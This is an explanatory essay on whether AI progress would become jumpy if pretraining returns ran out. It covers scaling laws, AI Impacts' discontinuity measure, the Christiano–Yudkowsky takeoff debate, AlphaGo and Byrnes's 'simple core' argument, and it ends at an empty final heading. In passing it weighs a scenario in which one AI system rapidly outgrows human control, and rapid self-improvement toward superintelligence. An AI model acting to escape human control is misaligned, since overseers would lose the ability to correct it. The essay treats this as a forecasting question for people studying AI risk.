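# Does dependence on new paradigms make AI progress more discontinuous?

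## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved for years by one dependable method, which is to train each generation with more computing power and more text than the last. People who forecast AI disagree about what would happen if that method stopped working. AI might then advance in jumps, because each further gain would depend on someone discovering a new method. It might also carry on much as before, or hardly improve until the next discovery. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), bases its safety plans on the expectation that large jumps will not happen. A developer that can roughly predict when its models will be able to, say, attack computer networks has time to prepare tests and defences, which it would not have if the ability arrived in a jump.

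### How language models get better

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage in making a language model. The model works through a very large corpus of text and learns to predict what comes next. Its error at that task, the loss, falls in a regular way as the training run gets bigger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviews the main evidence, including a study of 2020 in which Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends across six orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law, and it usually takes the form of a power law:

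$$L = aC^{-b}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run), and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. With an illustrative value of $b = 0.05$, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29 percent. Sevilla and Roldán estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. If compute multiplies by the same factor each year, the power law implies that the loss falls by the same percentage each year. Much of the smoothness in AI forecasts comes from combining steady compute growth with a power law.

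Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that from 2012 to 2023 the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly eleven every year. Researchers can measure a single technique on the same scale by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the technique's benefit. The eight-month figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from hundreds of tweaks or from two or three inventions.

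One way to train a model further after pretraining is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outputs that score well. To make a reasoning model, developers give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and let it write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A program checks the result, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cautions that the label "reasoning model" is slightly imprecise. Within a few months, developers began to use more RL, spend more compute when models answer, and have models produce reasoning text. These three changes overlap but are not identical.

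In this debate, a paradigm is a general method that many later improvements build on. Examples are pretraining transformers (the neural-network design behind nearly all language models) and RL on chains of thought. Google DeepMind defines the "current paradigm" much more broadly, as any approach that applies learning and search with large amounts of compute and data, which includes reasoning models. People can therefore agree on everything that happened in 2024 and still disagree about whether there was a paradigm shift. In the narrower sense, AI progress is paradigm-dependent when more input to the existing method brings little improvement and further progress needs a new method.

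### The argument in steps

The case that paradigm dependence makes progress less smooth runs as follows.

1. Forecasts of smooth progress rest on an input that grows smoothly, chiefly pretraining compute, and on many small technical improvements.
2. The returns to that input fall until more of it brings little.
3. What remains to carry progress is a few discrete discoveries.
4. So progress becomes less smooth.

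An earlier form of the argument predates reasoning models by years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on this dispute, quotes a remark that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tend to think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) is more likely to be "novel and dependent on new insights". In the newer form, new insights become essential only once pretraining stops producing gains.

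Hardly anyone denies that forecasts of smooth progress rely on the two things premise 1 names, growth in compute and many small improvements. The essay explains the reliance on small improvements by noting that nearly all technologies combine many lesser innovations. Engineers can usually get a somewhat worse result without a few of them, so whatever they can do a year from now, they could probably do slightly less well about five weeks earlier. Critics of premise 1 dispute whether past algorithmic gains came from many small improvements. If they came mostly from a couple of inventions, then growth in compute alone kept past progress smooth.

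The dispute over whether pretraining returns have run out is about premise 2, which needs careful wording because returns to scale in AI have always diminished. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once quantified this for computer programs written by AI. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 percent. A billion dollars would apparently raise it to about 80 percent, and a trillion to only 90. The absolute figures are long out of date. Record pass rates already exceeded them when CSET wrote, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. But the figures still illustrate how returns diminish under a power law, since each tenfold increase from $100 million upwards removes about a fifth of the remaining failures.

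The writer Gwern made much the same point in a November 2024 comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, saying that developers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used the resulting curves to design their models. Premise 2 therefore has to claim more than that returns diminish. It could mean that the curve itself bends and flattens, that developers can no longer pay for another multiplication of compute or find enough text to match it, or that lower loss stops producing abilities anyone wants. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

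Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. When pretraining flags, some other input could take over, such as compute for RL or compute at the moment of answering, and the stream of small improvements could continue. Those who think large research fields stay smooth whatever happens to any one method are attacking premise 3. In its favour one might cite *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which lists six landmarks on the way to present models:

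- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a layered network, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- chains of thought, with more compute at answering time, in 2024

A list of landmarks leaves out small improvements, so it cannot show that they contributed little, even though six steps in some seventy years do look like a few discrete discoveries. The record of who foresaw reasoning models also bears on premise 3, because a method is less discrete if several groups had been approaching it for years and weaker versions already worked.

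One can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a discovery can arrive on a particular day while its first version performs no better than the old method at its best. The Astral Codex Ten post predicts that the laboratories will try out proposals they already have, with "a few months of confusion" before scaling resumes from where it stopped. The arrival of reasoning models is one test of the argument's last step, which infers jumps in progress from discoveries. Other technologies provide more tests, especially microprocessors after about 2005, when an old source of speed gains ran out.

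### Measuring a discontinuity

Claims about jumps are hard to compare without a unit. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supplies one. A discontinuity occurs when a single advance pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. The working formula, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, subtracts the time that really passed:

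$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and those of a hundred years or more as large. The researchers call a discontinuity "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it, and they know of ten events that were both robust and large.

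Their first illustration was computer chess, where they saw a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the notable jump in the same rating list in 2008 and measures it at four years. Part of that jump reflects a change in testing conditions, because the Swedish association that rates the programs moved some of them to much faster computers at about the time a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The jump is too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' thresholds.

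How many discontinuities a researcher finds depends heavily on which curve they fit to past data. If they expect linear or exponential growth, records for the size of Royal Navy ships contain eleven moderate discontinuities on one measure of size and six on another. The records contain none if they fit a suitable hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

Measuring discontinuities in years of past progress also makes the threshold hard to reach in a field that already moves fast. An AI release could surprise everyone in the field and still fall far short of AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year. Against that trend, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single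 release to score about 60 points above expectation. The entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the leading model of June 2026 was about 36 points.

### Level jumps, slope changes and stalls

"Less smooth" covers several patterns, which a single number can fail to distinguish. The invented series below all gain two points a year until year 3, then diverge.

| Pattern | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
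|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Level jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 132 | 134 | 136 | 138 |
| Slope change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| Stall | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 106 | 107 | 107 | 108 |
| Stall, then catch-up | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 114 |

In a level jump, the measure rises once above its trend and then climbs at the old pace. The 26 points gained in year 4 equal thirteen years of progress at the old pace, so the discontinuity is twelve years. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace. Here the measure gains six points a year from year 4 on, and no single step is more than two years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts would treat the faster pace as the new normal from its third point, so it would never record a ten-year discontinuity in this series. Yet after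 a decade at the faster pace, the measure would be 40 points above the old trend, which equals twenty years of progress at the old pace. For most practical purposes, this gap matters more than the level jump.

A one-off rise and a steeper trend often come together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record that was nineteen years ahead of trend, and the average yearly gain in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. For reasoning models, Epoch AI's best-fitting curves on three of four measures also combine a one-off rise with a steeper slope.

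A stall is a period in which a measure grows much more slowly than before, as in the fourth series, which gains two points instead of eight over four years. The last series stays flat for three years and then rises eight points in one, yet its discontinuity on the AI Impacts measure is zero. That measure is calculated from a list of records, and flat years add no entry. The calculation therefore runs from 106 in year 3 to 114 in year 7, which is four years' worth of progress in four years.

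### Fast progress and sudden inventions

Continuous progress can be fast. A measure that has always doubled every year grows a thousandfold in ten years without departing from its trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capability will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort would rise sharply, and capability could jump within months while still following its trend relative to those inputs. Much of the older debate was about takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than people. The researcher Paul Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, but still puts the gap between "merely very powerful" AI and "incredibly powerful" AI at years rather than decades. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden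 change of slope as a discontinuity, which AI Impacts' formula does not, and this difference explains some apparent disagreements.

A design can likewise change abruptly without an abrupt change in performance. New transatlantic cables switched from copper to optical fibre during the 1980s, yet AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in total bandwidth across the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018. It also found none in error rates from AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest turned the field towards deep learning, although it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison. So even an accurate account of AI progress as a sequence of inventions doesn't show whether capability changed abruptly.

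There are three competing views of what would happen if pretraining stopped producing gains. On the smooth view, many researchers working on many partial substitutes would keep capability close to its trend, even as one method replaced another. On the jump view, finding a missing insight would lift capability far above trend. The jump would be larger because of the compute overhang, the existing computing power that the new method could use immediately. On the stall view, capability would grow slowly until the next discovery, and nobody can schedule when that will happen.

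## The view that large research fields keep progress smooth

Engineers can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology a little earlier, and the best-known argument for smooth progress in AI applies this to AGI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that we should expect someone to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the full version, because the worse one is easier to work out. He also argued that the worse system would already transform the world, bringing nearly as much economic growth and military power as its successor. The argument depends on this second claim, because a precursor that nobody can use would not spread the change over time.

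Christiano also made a testable prediction based on this idea. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano, the leading defender of continuity, told the blog's author that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

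Part of Christiano's reasoning is about investors. If a company can raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that merely transforms the world, and collect half a year of enormous profits. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) go through the essay passage by passage, with objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Christiano's main opponent on this question. Yudkowsky replies that a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost none of its effect.

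The argument holds only for things people are trying to improve. Christiano concedes that features of a technology which nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from near zero to millions overnight. Christiano expects no such oversight in AI, because developers will be working hard on usefulness. That seems right for abilities that developers already measure and sell, but less obviously so for an ability that nobody has yet tried to train.

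### Many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he points to a large literature that, he says, clearly shows that most of the value in innovation lies in many small innovations. He accepts that progress is sometimes "lumpy", his word for coming in a few large packages, as with nuclear weapons or the origin of humans. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records the same view, that there are many small advances and occasionally a few bigger ones.

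Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, still called very lumpy technical advances quite rare. He also gave a probability of much less than one percent to a scenario in which one AI system rapidly outgrows human control. That scenario requires an advance that is very lumpy, improves abilities broadly and is kept secret by one project for a long time, and Hanson multiplies the low probabilities of all three. His estimate therefore doesn't apply to a jump in the field's best performance, which requires only a very lumpy advance.

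Why many small gains should add up to a smooth total is a matter of statistics. Suppose a field makes $N$ useful contributions in an average year. They arrive independently, at random moments, and each adds the same amount $g$ to some measure of progress. (Gains in AI usually multiply, so the measure should be logarithmic, which turns multiplication into addition.) The number of contributions in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $N$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{N}$. Dividing the typical deviation in a year's progress by the average gives:

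$$\text{relative yearly variation} = \frac{g\sqrt{N}}{gN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If a field averages 100 contributions a year, its annual progress typically differs from the average by about 10 percent, and fewer than one year in a million would have less than half the usual progress. If it averages one contribution a year, the typical difference is 100 percent. About 37 percent of years have no progress, and 26 percent have at least twice the average.

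Steady growth in computing power damps the variation further. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, algorithms supply about 43 percent of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale. Suppose for illustration that compute grows like clockwork:

| Average number of algorithmic contributions a year | Variation in total progress while compute grows | Variation if compute stops contributing |
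|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 100% |
| 100 | 4% | 10% |

The top row supports the view that progress will become rougher once pretraining runs out. In the bottom row, a field with 100 separate gains a year loses more than half its speed when that happens but does not become very erratic, so the smooth view can still hold.

### What breaks the statistics

Real contributions differ in size, and a few large ones can undo the averaging. The general formula replaces $N$ with an effective number:

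$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times \frac{(\text{mean size})^2}{\text{mean of the squared sizes}}$$

Suppose a field makes, on average, 100 contributions of size 1 and one of size 100 each year. The large contributions supply half of all progress. The effective number of contributions is about 4, and the yearly variation is about 50 percent. Counting papers would misleadingly suggest smooth progress, since 99 percent of contributions are small, because smoothness depends on the share of the total gain that the large ones supply.

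Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI is unusual in this respect. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, papers from most disciplines follow nearly the same curve, which is roughly lognormal (many small values and a long tail of large ones). Hanson argued that if machine learning advanced in bigger lumps than other sciences, its citations should be more unequal too. He expected them to be about as unequal as those in other fields. He soon saw a gap in the test himself. Citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field instead of its size, in which case every field would produce the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He suggested data on the value of patents as more directly relevant.

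Even a clean result would show only that AI progress is about as lumpy as progress in other fields, not how lumpy progress is in all of them. If contribution sizes follow a lognormal distribution, the lumpiness depends heavily on their spread. When the logarithm of contribution size has a standard deviation of 1, 100 contributions smooth progress as well as 37 equal ones would. With a standard deviation of 2, they do no better than two equal ones.

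Contributions may also fail to be independent. If a field produces 100 contributions a year, the value of each typically varies by 100 percent, and any two have a correlation of 0.04, then the total varies by about 22 percent, compared with 10 percent if they were independent. Adding more contributions can't bring that below 20 percent. Contributions to AI have an obvious reason to be correlated, since many of them refine the same method. A hundred ways to make pretraining more efficient look like a hundred separate sources of progress while pretraining works, but they would all lose value together if pretraining stopped producing gains.

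A reader who replied to Hanson's post raised a different problem. The model assumes that gains add up one at a time, so it fails where several pieces are worthless until the last one is in place. For example, the first nuclear bomb combined many improvements that individually added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could produce, but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Why a large field might smooth even a discovery

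A new paradigm is by definition a large contribution, so the argument that many small contributions average out to smooth progress doesn't apply to it. Defenders of continuity need other reasons to think that a field's size and wealth make the effect of a discovery less abrupt. They have several, which apply at different stages of the discovery's development.

Before a discovery, many groups in a large field can search at the same time. Suppose one group working alone would need 20 years on average to find a new method, with the same small chance of success each month. With ten independent groups, the first success would take two years on average, and the typical error in a forecast of its date would shrink from 20 years to two. The next group would follow about 2.2 years later on average, even if it learned nothing from the first. In practice it would learn a good deal, because rival groups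 read the same papers, hire from the same pool of people and notice the same promising results. Secrecy weakens this effect, and a laboratory's steady progress over two years of private work may look like a leap to everyone outside.

AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* finds that the first versions of a discovery almost always have very low practical value, and that rapid improvement follows. Christiano thought the size of a discontinuity depends mostly on whether developers build the first version before or after the point where it would have a very large impact, and that they usually build it somewhat before. In 2021 he gave the example of Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing computer code, which he considered a radically better demonstration than anything earlier but still not useful.

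A promising method in a small field may go unnoticed until it beats the established one. But where a better method is worth billions, investors and rival laboratories have reason to back a weak early version while it is still behind. Its fastest improvement then happens below the frontier, the best performance available from any method, so a record of the frontier does not show it.

Finally, developers switch to a new method only when it is at least slightly better than the old one. In the invented example below, the old method starts at 100 points and gains two a year, while the new one starts at 70 and gains eight.

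| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 116 |
| New method | 70 | 78 | 86 | 94 | 102 | 110 | 118 | 126 | 134 |
| Best available, if developers switch at the crossing | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 118 | 126 | 134 |
| Best available, if nobody tries the new method until year 8 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 134 |

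If developers switch in year 5, the frontier doesn't jump, but it advances four times as fast from then on. Late adoption therefore protects against sudden jumps in level, but not against changes in the rate of progress. Similarly, Christiano expects a somewhat rapid change in the rate of progress when AI's contribution to a task overtakes the human one, because the faster-growing part has begun to dominate the sum.

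In the last row, the new method's potential follows the same path, but neglect keeps anyone from discovering it until year 8, when the frontier rises by 20 points at once. On AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of nine years. A neglected method's potential can grow partly because of the compute overhang, as the industry builds more and faster chips for other purposes.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

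People on both sides of the debate often cite Go, a board game long considered much harder for computers than chess. In 2015 and 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successors learned entirely by playing against themselves and became far stronger. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that AI can improve suddenly. In a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to work out how large the jump had been.

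Christiano first measured progress in stones, the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's estimate, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, about four years earlier, and extra computing power during play accounted for one of those stones. On these numbers, that version was barely ahead of trend. Christiano saw a larger departure from trend in the best later system, which gained about eight more stones. (The two men call it AlphaZero, but the chart in question comes from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero.) He initially estimated that the whole advance was five or six years ahead of trend.

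Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. The obvious measure was Elo, the rating system familiar from chess, and he suspected that someone had gone looking in hindsight for a measure that made events look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of past progress dated from 2014. But he also redid the sum:

- The new system stood about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs.
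- The old rate of progress was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth.
- It had taken about five years, which put the system 11 years ahead.
- More powerful hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top.

That suggested seven to nine years. His best guess, all things considered, was ten, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

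So the defender of smooth progress ended with an estimate at the threshold where AI Impacts starts to count a discontinuity as moderate. The estimate had roughly doubled within one conversation, which suggests that nobody should rely heavily on any particular value. Still, the estimate rules out the claim that nothing unusual happened in Go.

Christiano's defence is that there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go" before AlphaGo, which took much more engineering effort than any earlier attempt. When a large team at a rich company takes over a problem from a lone programmer, progress per year rises sharply even if progress per unit of effort stays on trend. He called it a prediction of his view that people can more easily improve things on which nobody has spent much. He also admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games, so his explanation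 remains a plausible hypothesis until someone plots playing strength against spending.

Hanson interpreted the same evidence differently. He wrote that one large gain like AlphaGo Zero should hardly change estimates about AI research, just as one very large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size. Two such gains in a row would be stronger evidence. This reasoning is sound if the initial estimate is reliable. Yudkowsky, however, would count AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the language model GPT-3 as further large gains.

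Yudkowsky asked whether AGI is more like a single innovation or like a measure of performance across a whole industry, and Christiano agreed that this described their disagreement. Christiano thinks that innovations start small and become industries as they grow, and that big jumps get much rarer along the way. He argues that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He considers the atomic bomb closer to a single innovation than almost anything else, but points out that the country that built it accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and that the project took years and tens of billions of dollars. A jump that expensive comes from a leading spender, because few outsiders could afford it.

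### Rich field, neglected alternatives

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI R&D and about $100 billion on computer hardware R&D. He expected AI spending to climb towards the trillions before AI transformed the economy. He argued that by then nobody could repeat what DeepMind did in Go, because any newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions.

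AI has become a far larger business since then. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs of 2024 used about 64 times as much compute as those of 2021, but this is growth in one method. A company that spends a billion dollars on a larger pretraining run makes the field a billion dollars bigger without adding anyone to the search for a method that could replace pretraining.

Christiano's explanation depends on how much money is spent on the particular problem, and the wealth of the surrounding industry is a poor guide to that. In 2015, computing was already among the world's richest industries and DeepMind belonged to Google, yet Go programs had been neglected until one company decided to invest in them. For paradigm dependence, the relevant figure is spending on methods that could replace the present one.

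The earlier example of parallel search can illustrate how herding delays discovery. Suppose a field now has 100 groups, each of which would need 20 years on average to find the new method alone. If all of them looked for it, the first would succeed in about two and a half months on average. If 95 work on the established method and five on the alternative, the average wait is four years, and the next independent discovery comes about five years after that. The field has the same resources in both cases, but with herding, the first group to find the method could have a long lead unless the other 95 copy it quickly.

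Wealth does give researchers some reason to try unusual ideas. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of two halves the cost of a training run, so it saves half a billion dollars on a billion-dollar run, and researchers can often test an idea at small scale for a tiny fraction of that. The incentive is strongest for techniques that fit into existing systems and improve results immediately. Researchers who back a method that scores 70 when the standard one scores 100 can expect to look foolish for several years. Christiano observed in 2021 that new techniques in deep learning were increasingly equivalent to a modest increase in model size, with fewer big surprises. He took this as a sign that the industry was maturing. The same pattern would appear, at least for a while, if everyone in the field had stopped exploring very different approaches.

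AI Impacts' study of past advances found that major advances tend to emerge while the relevant experts still disagree broadly about what is likely to work. This disagreement keeps some researchers on unfashionable approaches, which the smooth view depends on. It also helps the opposing view, because investors looking for the next method get no clear signal about which one to fund.

Much then depends on how long a new method spends in its weak phase. In *Takeoff speeds*, progress is smooth because people see a precursor and act on it, which takes time. They had plenty of time with older technologies. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) describes changes that took decades or centuries from the first practical invention, partly because people had to redesign whole systems, such as the layout of factories, around the new machine. But a new way to train AI can often run on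 chips that are already installed. A field that needs two years to move its money and people can respond in time to the method in the table, which takes five years to catch up with the old one, but not to a method that catches up in six months.

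## The view that a missing insight would cause a jump

People who expect jumps agree that every technology has precursors, but they think a precursor can contain most of the ideas without delivering most of the results. If they are right, researchers can work on a method for years with little success, then see performance leap when they find the last idea. The weak early versions that the smooth view relies on would give nobody a reason to act.

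### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky made this case in his objections to *Takeoff speeds*, as Yudkowsky and Christiano record. He rejects the inference that if a slightly worse AI comes before a powerful one, it will already have transformed the world. If a powerful AI needs twenty critical insights and an earlier system has nineteen, the earlier system need not have 95 percent of its successor's intelligence, and even if it did, it might have less than a tenth of the effect. Either step, from insights to ability or from ability to effect, can be abrupt.

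His cleanest example is the first critical nuclear pile, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it went critical there was a pile that was almost critical, and it produced hardly any power. Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. While $k$ is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to a finite total:

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

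With $k$ at 0.95 the total is 20 neutrons, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. At 1.001 the total grows without limit, and after 10,000 generations one neutron has become about 22,000 on average. Yudkowsky applies the values 0.999 and 1.001 to AI systems that improve AI. Christiano expects mediocre self-improvers before great ones, and Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

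The pile also supports part of the smooth view. A physicist who plotted $1-k$ would have seen it shrink steadily towards zero, with no jump. Yudkowsky grants that some step in any process is continuous, but thinks this often doesn't help, because the continuous quantity may not be the one that changes anything. He says the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. He also says nobody published all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin a year early and got a currency with a tenth of the transactions.

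The second step, from ability to effect, can hide progress even when ability rises smoothly. Yudkowsky says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change almost nothing. He expects the economy to absorb AI so slowly that world output stays near its usual growth rate until an AI can bypass the slow parts. This contradicts Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling.

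AI Impacts argues that a threshold of this sort need not cause a jump in value for money. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed may jump, but buyers will pay much more for the better gun. The researchers describe this argument as theoretical and do not know how well the evidence supports it. It also assumes that people can see the threshold and spend money to reach it, whereas someone missing the twentieth insight may not know that it exists or how much it would cost to find.

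A weakness of Yudkowsky's position is that it predicts little about the years before the jump. When Christiano pressed him for predictions they could bet on, Yudkowsky replied that his more confident claims were about a later stage of AI. Almost any course of progress before the jump would fit his view, so what happens in those years can do little to refute or support it.

### What chimpanzees are evidence of

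Yudkowsky's most important example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech", as he puts it, but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the environment. If a small change in brains made such a large difference, a small change in AI designs might too.

Christiano replies with his point about features that nobody is optimising. He argues that natural selection, unlike AI developers, did not optimise for usefulness in this sense. If a general ability to learn is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as early as possible, and the first systems to have it will be weaker than people.

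Yudkowsky accepts that this last claim is very plausible, and that deliberate optimisation should make the curve look at least somewhat different. But he thinks the reply misses what the example shows about the space of possible designs. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet by adding a fairly small number of genes it produced a brain that could also build nuclear power stations. So some small changes improve performance across a huge range of tasks, regardless of what the search process was optimising for. Developers who stumbled on such a change in software could then give the system a hundred times more compute, whereas evolution could not scale up the brain that much within a skull.

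AI Impacts doubts that individual brainpower explains the difference between the effects of humans and chimpanzees. People may owe much of their success to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover. In that case, the comparison largely measures accumulated culture. AI Impacts also points out that if the ideal AGI is much smarter than a person, then people prove that lesser general intelligences can function.

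The rejoinder shows that a small design change can have very broad effects, because this has happened at least once. But we can't infer from it how often researchers should expect to find such a change, or how strong the first version will be. The strength of the first version matters more for jumps, since a very general method that starts out worse than existing systems at everything would still leave time to react.

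### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks their developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He expects that someone will eventually find the core, and that building superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) will then take little compute or engineering.

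Byrnes uses the human brain as his existence proof. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm spread over some 100 million similar units, which starts from a random state and learns everything else. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a rather small genome. Yet with this one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. There are dozens of conflicting theories about how the units work, and the simulations built on some of them have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

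Brains prove that some physical process can learn this well, but it is less clear that the process is simple, or even unfamiliar. A commenter under the post points to the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. If he is right, the brain's advantage would lie in scale or hardware. The short genome doesn't settle the question either, because it limits how long the instructions for such a process can be but not how hard they are to find.

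Byrnes's estimates of what would follow are extreme by the standards of the field. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most about two years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that, by his account, the same stretch takes in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for rapid AI progress. He also thinks training a system of human ability would take roughly one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. He defends the hardware figure elsewhere and states without argument his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, so the essay is best read as an account of what follows if those premises are true.

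He expects so little work near the end because a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, rather than by imitating people. Language models become capable quickly because they imitate human text, but this naturally limits them to what people already know. Getting a brain-like system to human level would be hard, but getting it further would take little more than extra training, because whatever got it that far without copying people should also get it past them. The method would therefore look unimportant for most of its development, and few people outside a small research community would pay attention to it.

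### If it existed, would someone have found it?

The obvious objection is that companies would already have found anything so valuable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely come from sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. He gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, the first version of Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Its proof may turn out to be short and elegant, and nobody would infer from the long wait that no proof exists.

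AI Impacts discusses a general version of this idea, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, researchers might find it in a few steps or even one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. Deep learning might already be the one algorithm, in which case the remaining work would mostly be gathering enough hardware, which should ordinarily give continuous progress.

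The researchers consider the argument weak. They reply that people have invented many simple things but large discontinuities are rare, so any one simple invention is unlikely to cause one, even if simple inventions cause more than their share. To change their minds, they would want a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence, missed by past searches, that very simple inventions tend to produce discontinuities. Byrnes's argument from the cortex bears on the first point. Suitcase wheels and Bitcoin provide little evidence for the second, because examples chosen for having been sudden can't show how often simple inventions are sudden.

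### Naming the bottleneck

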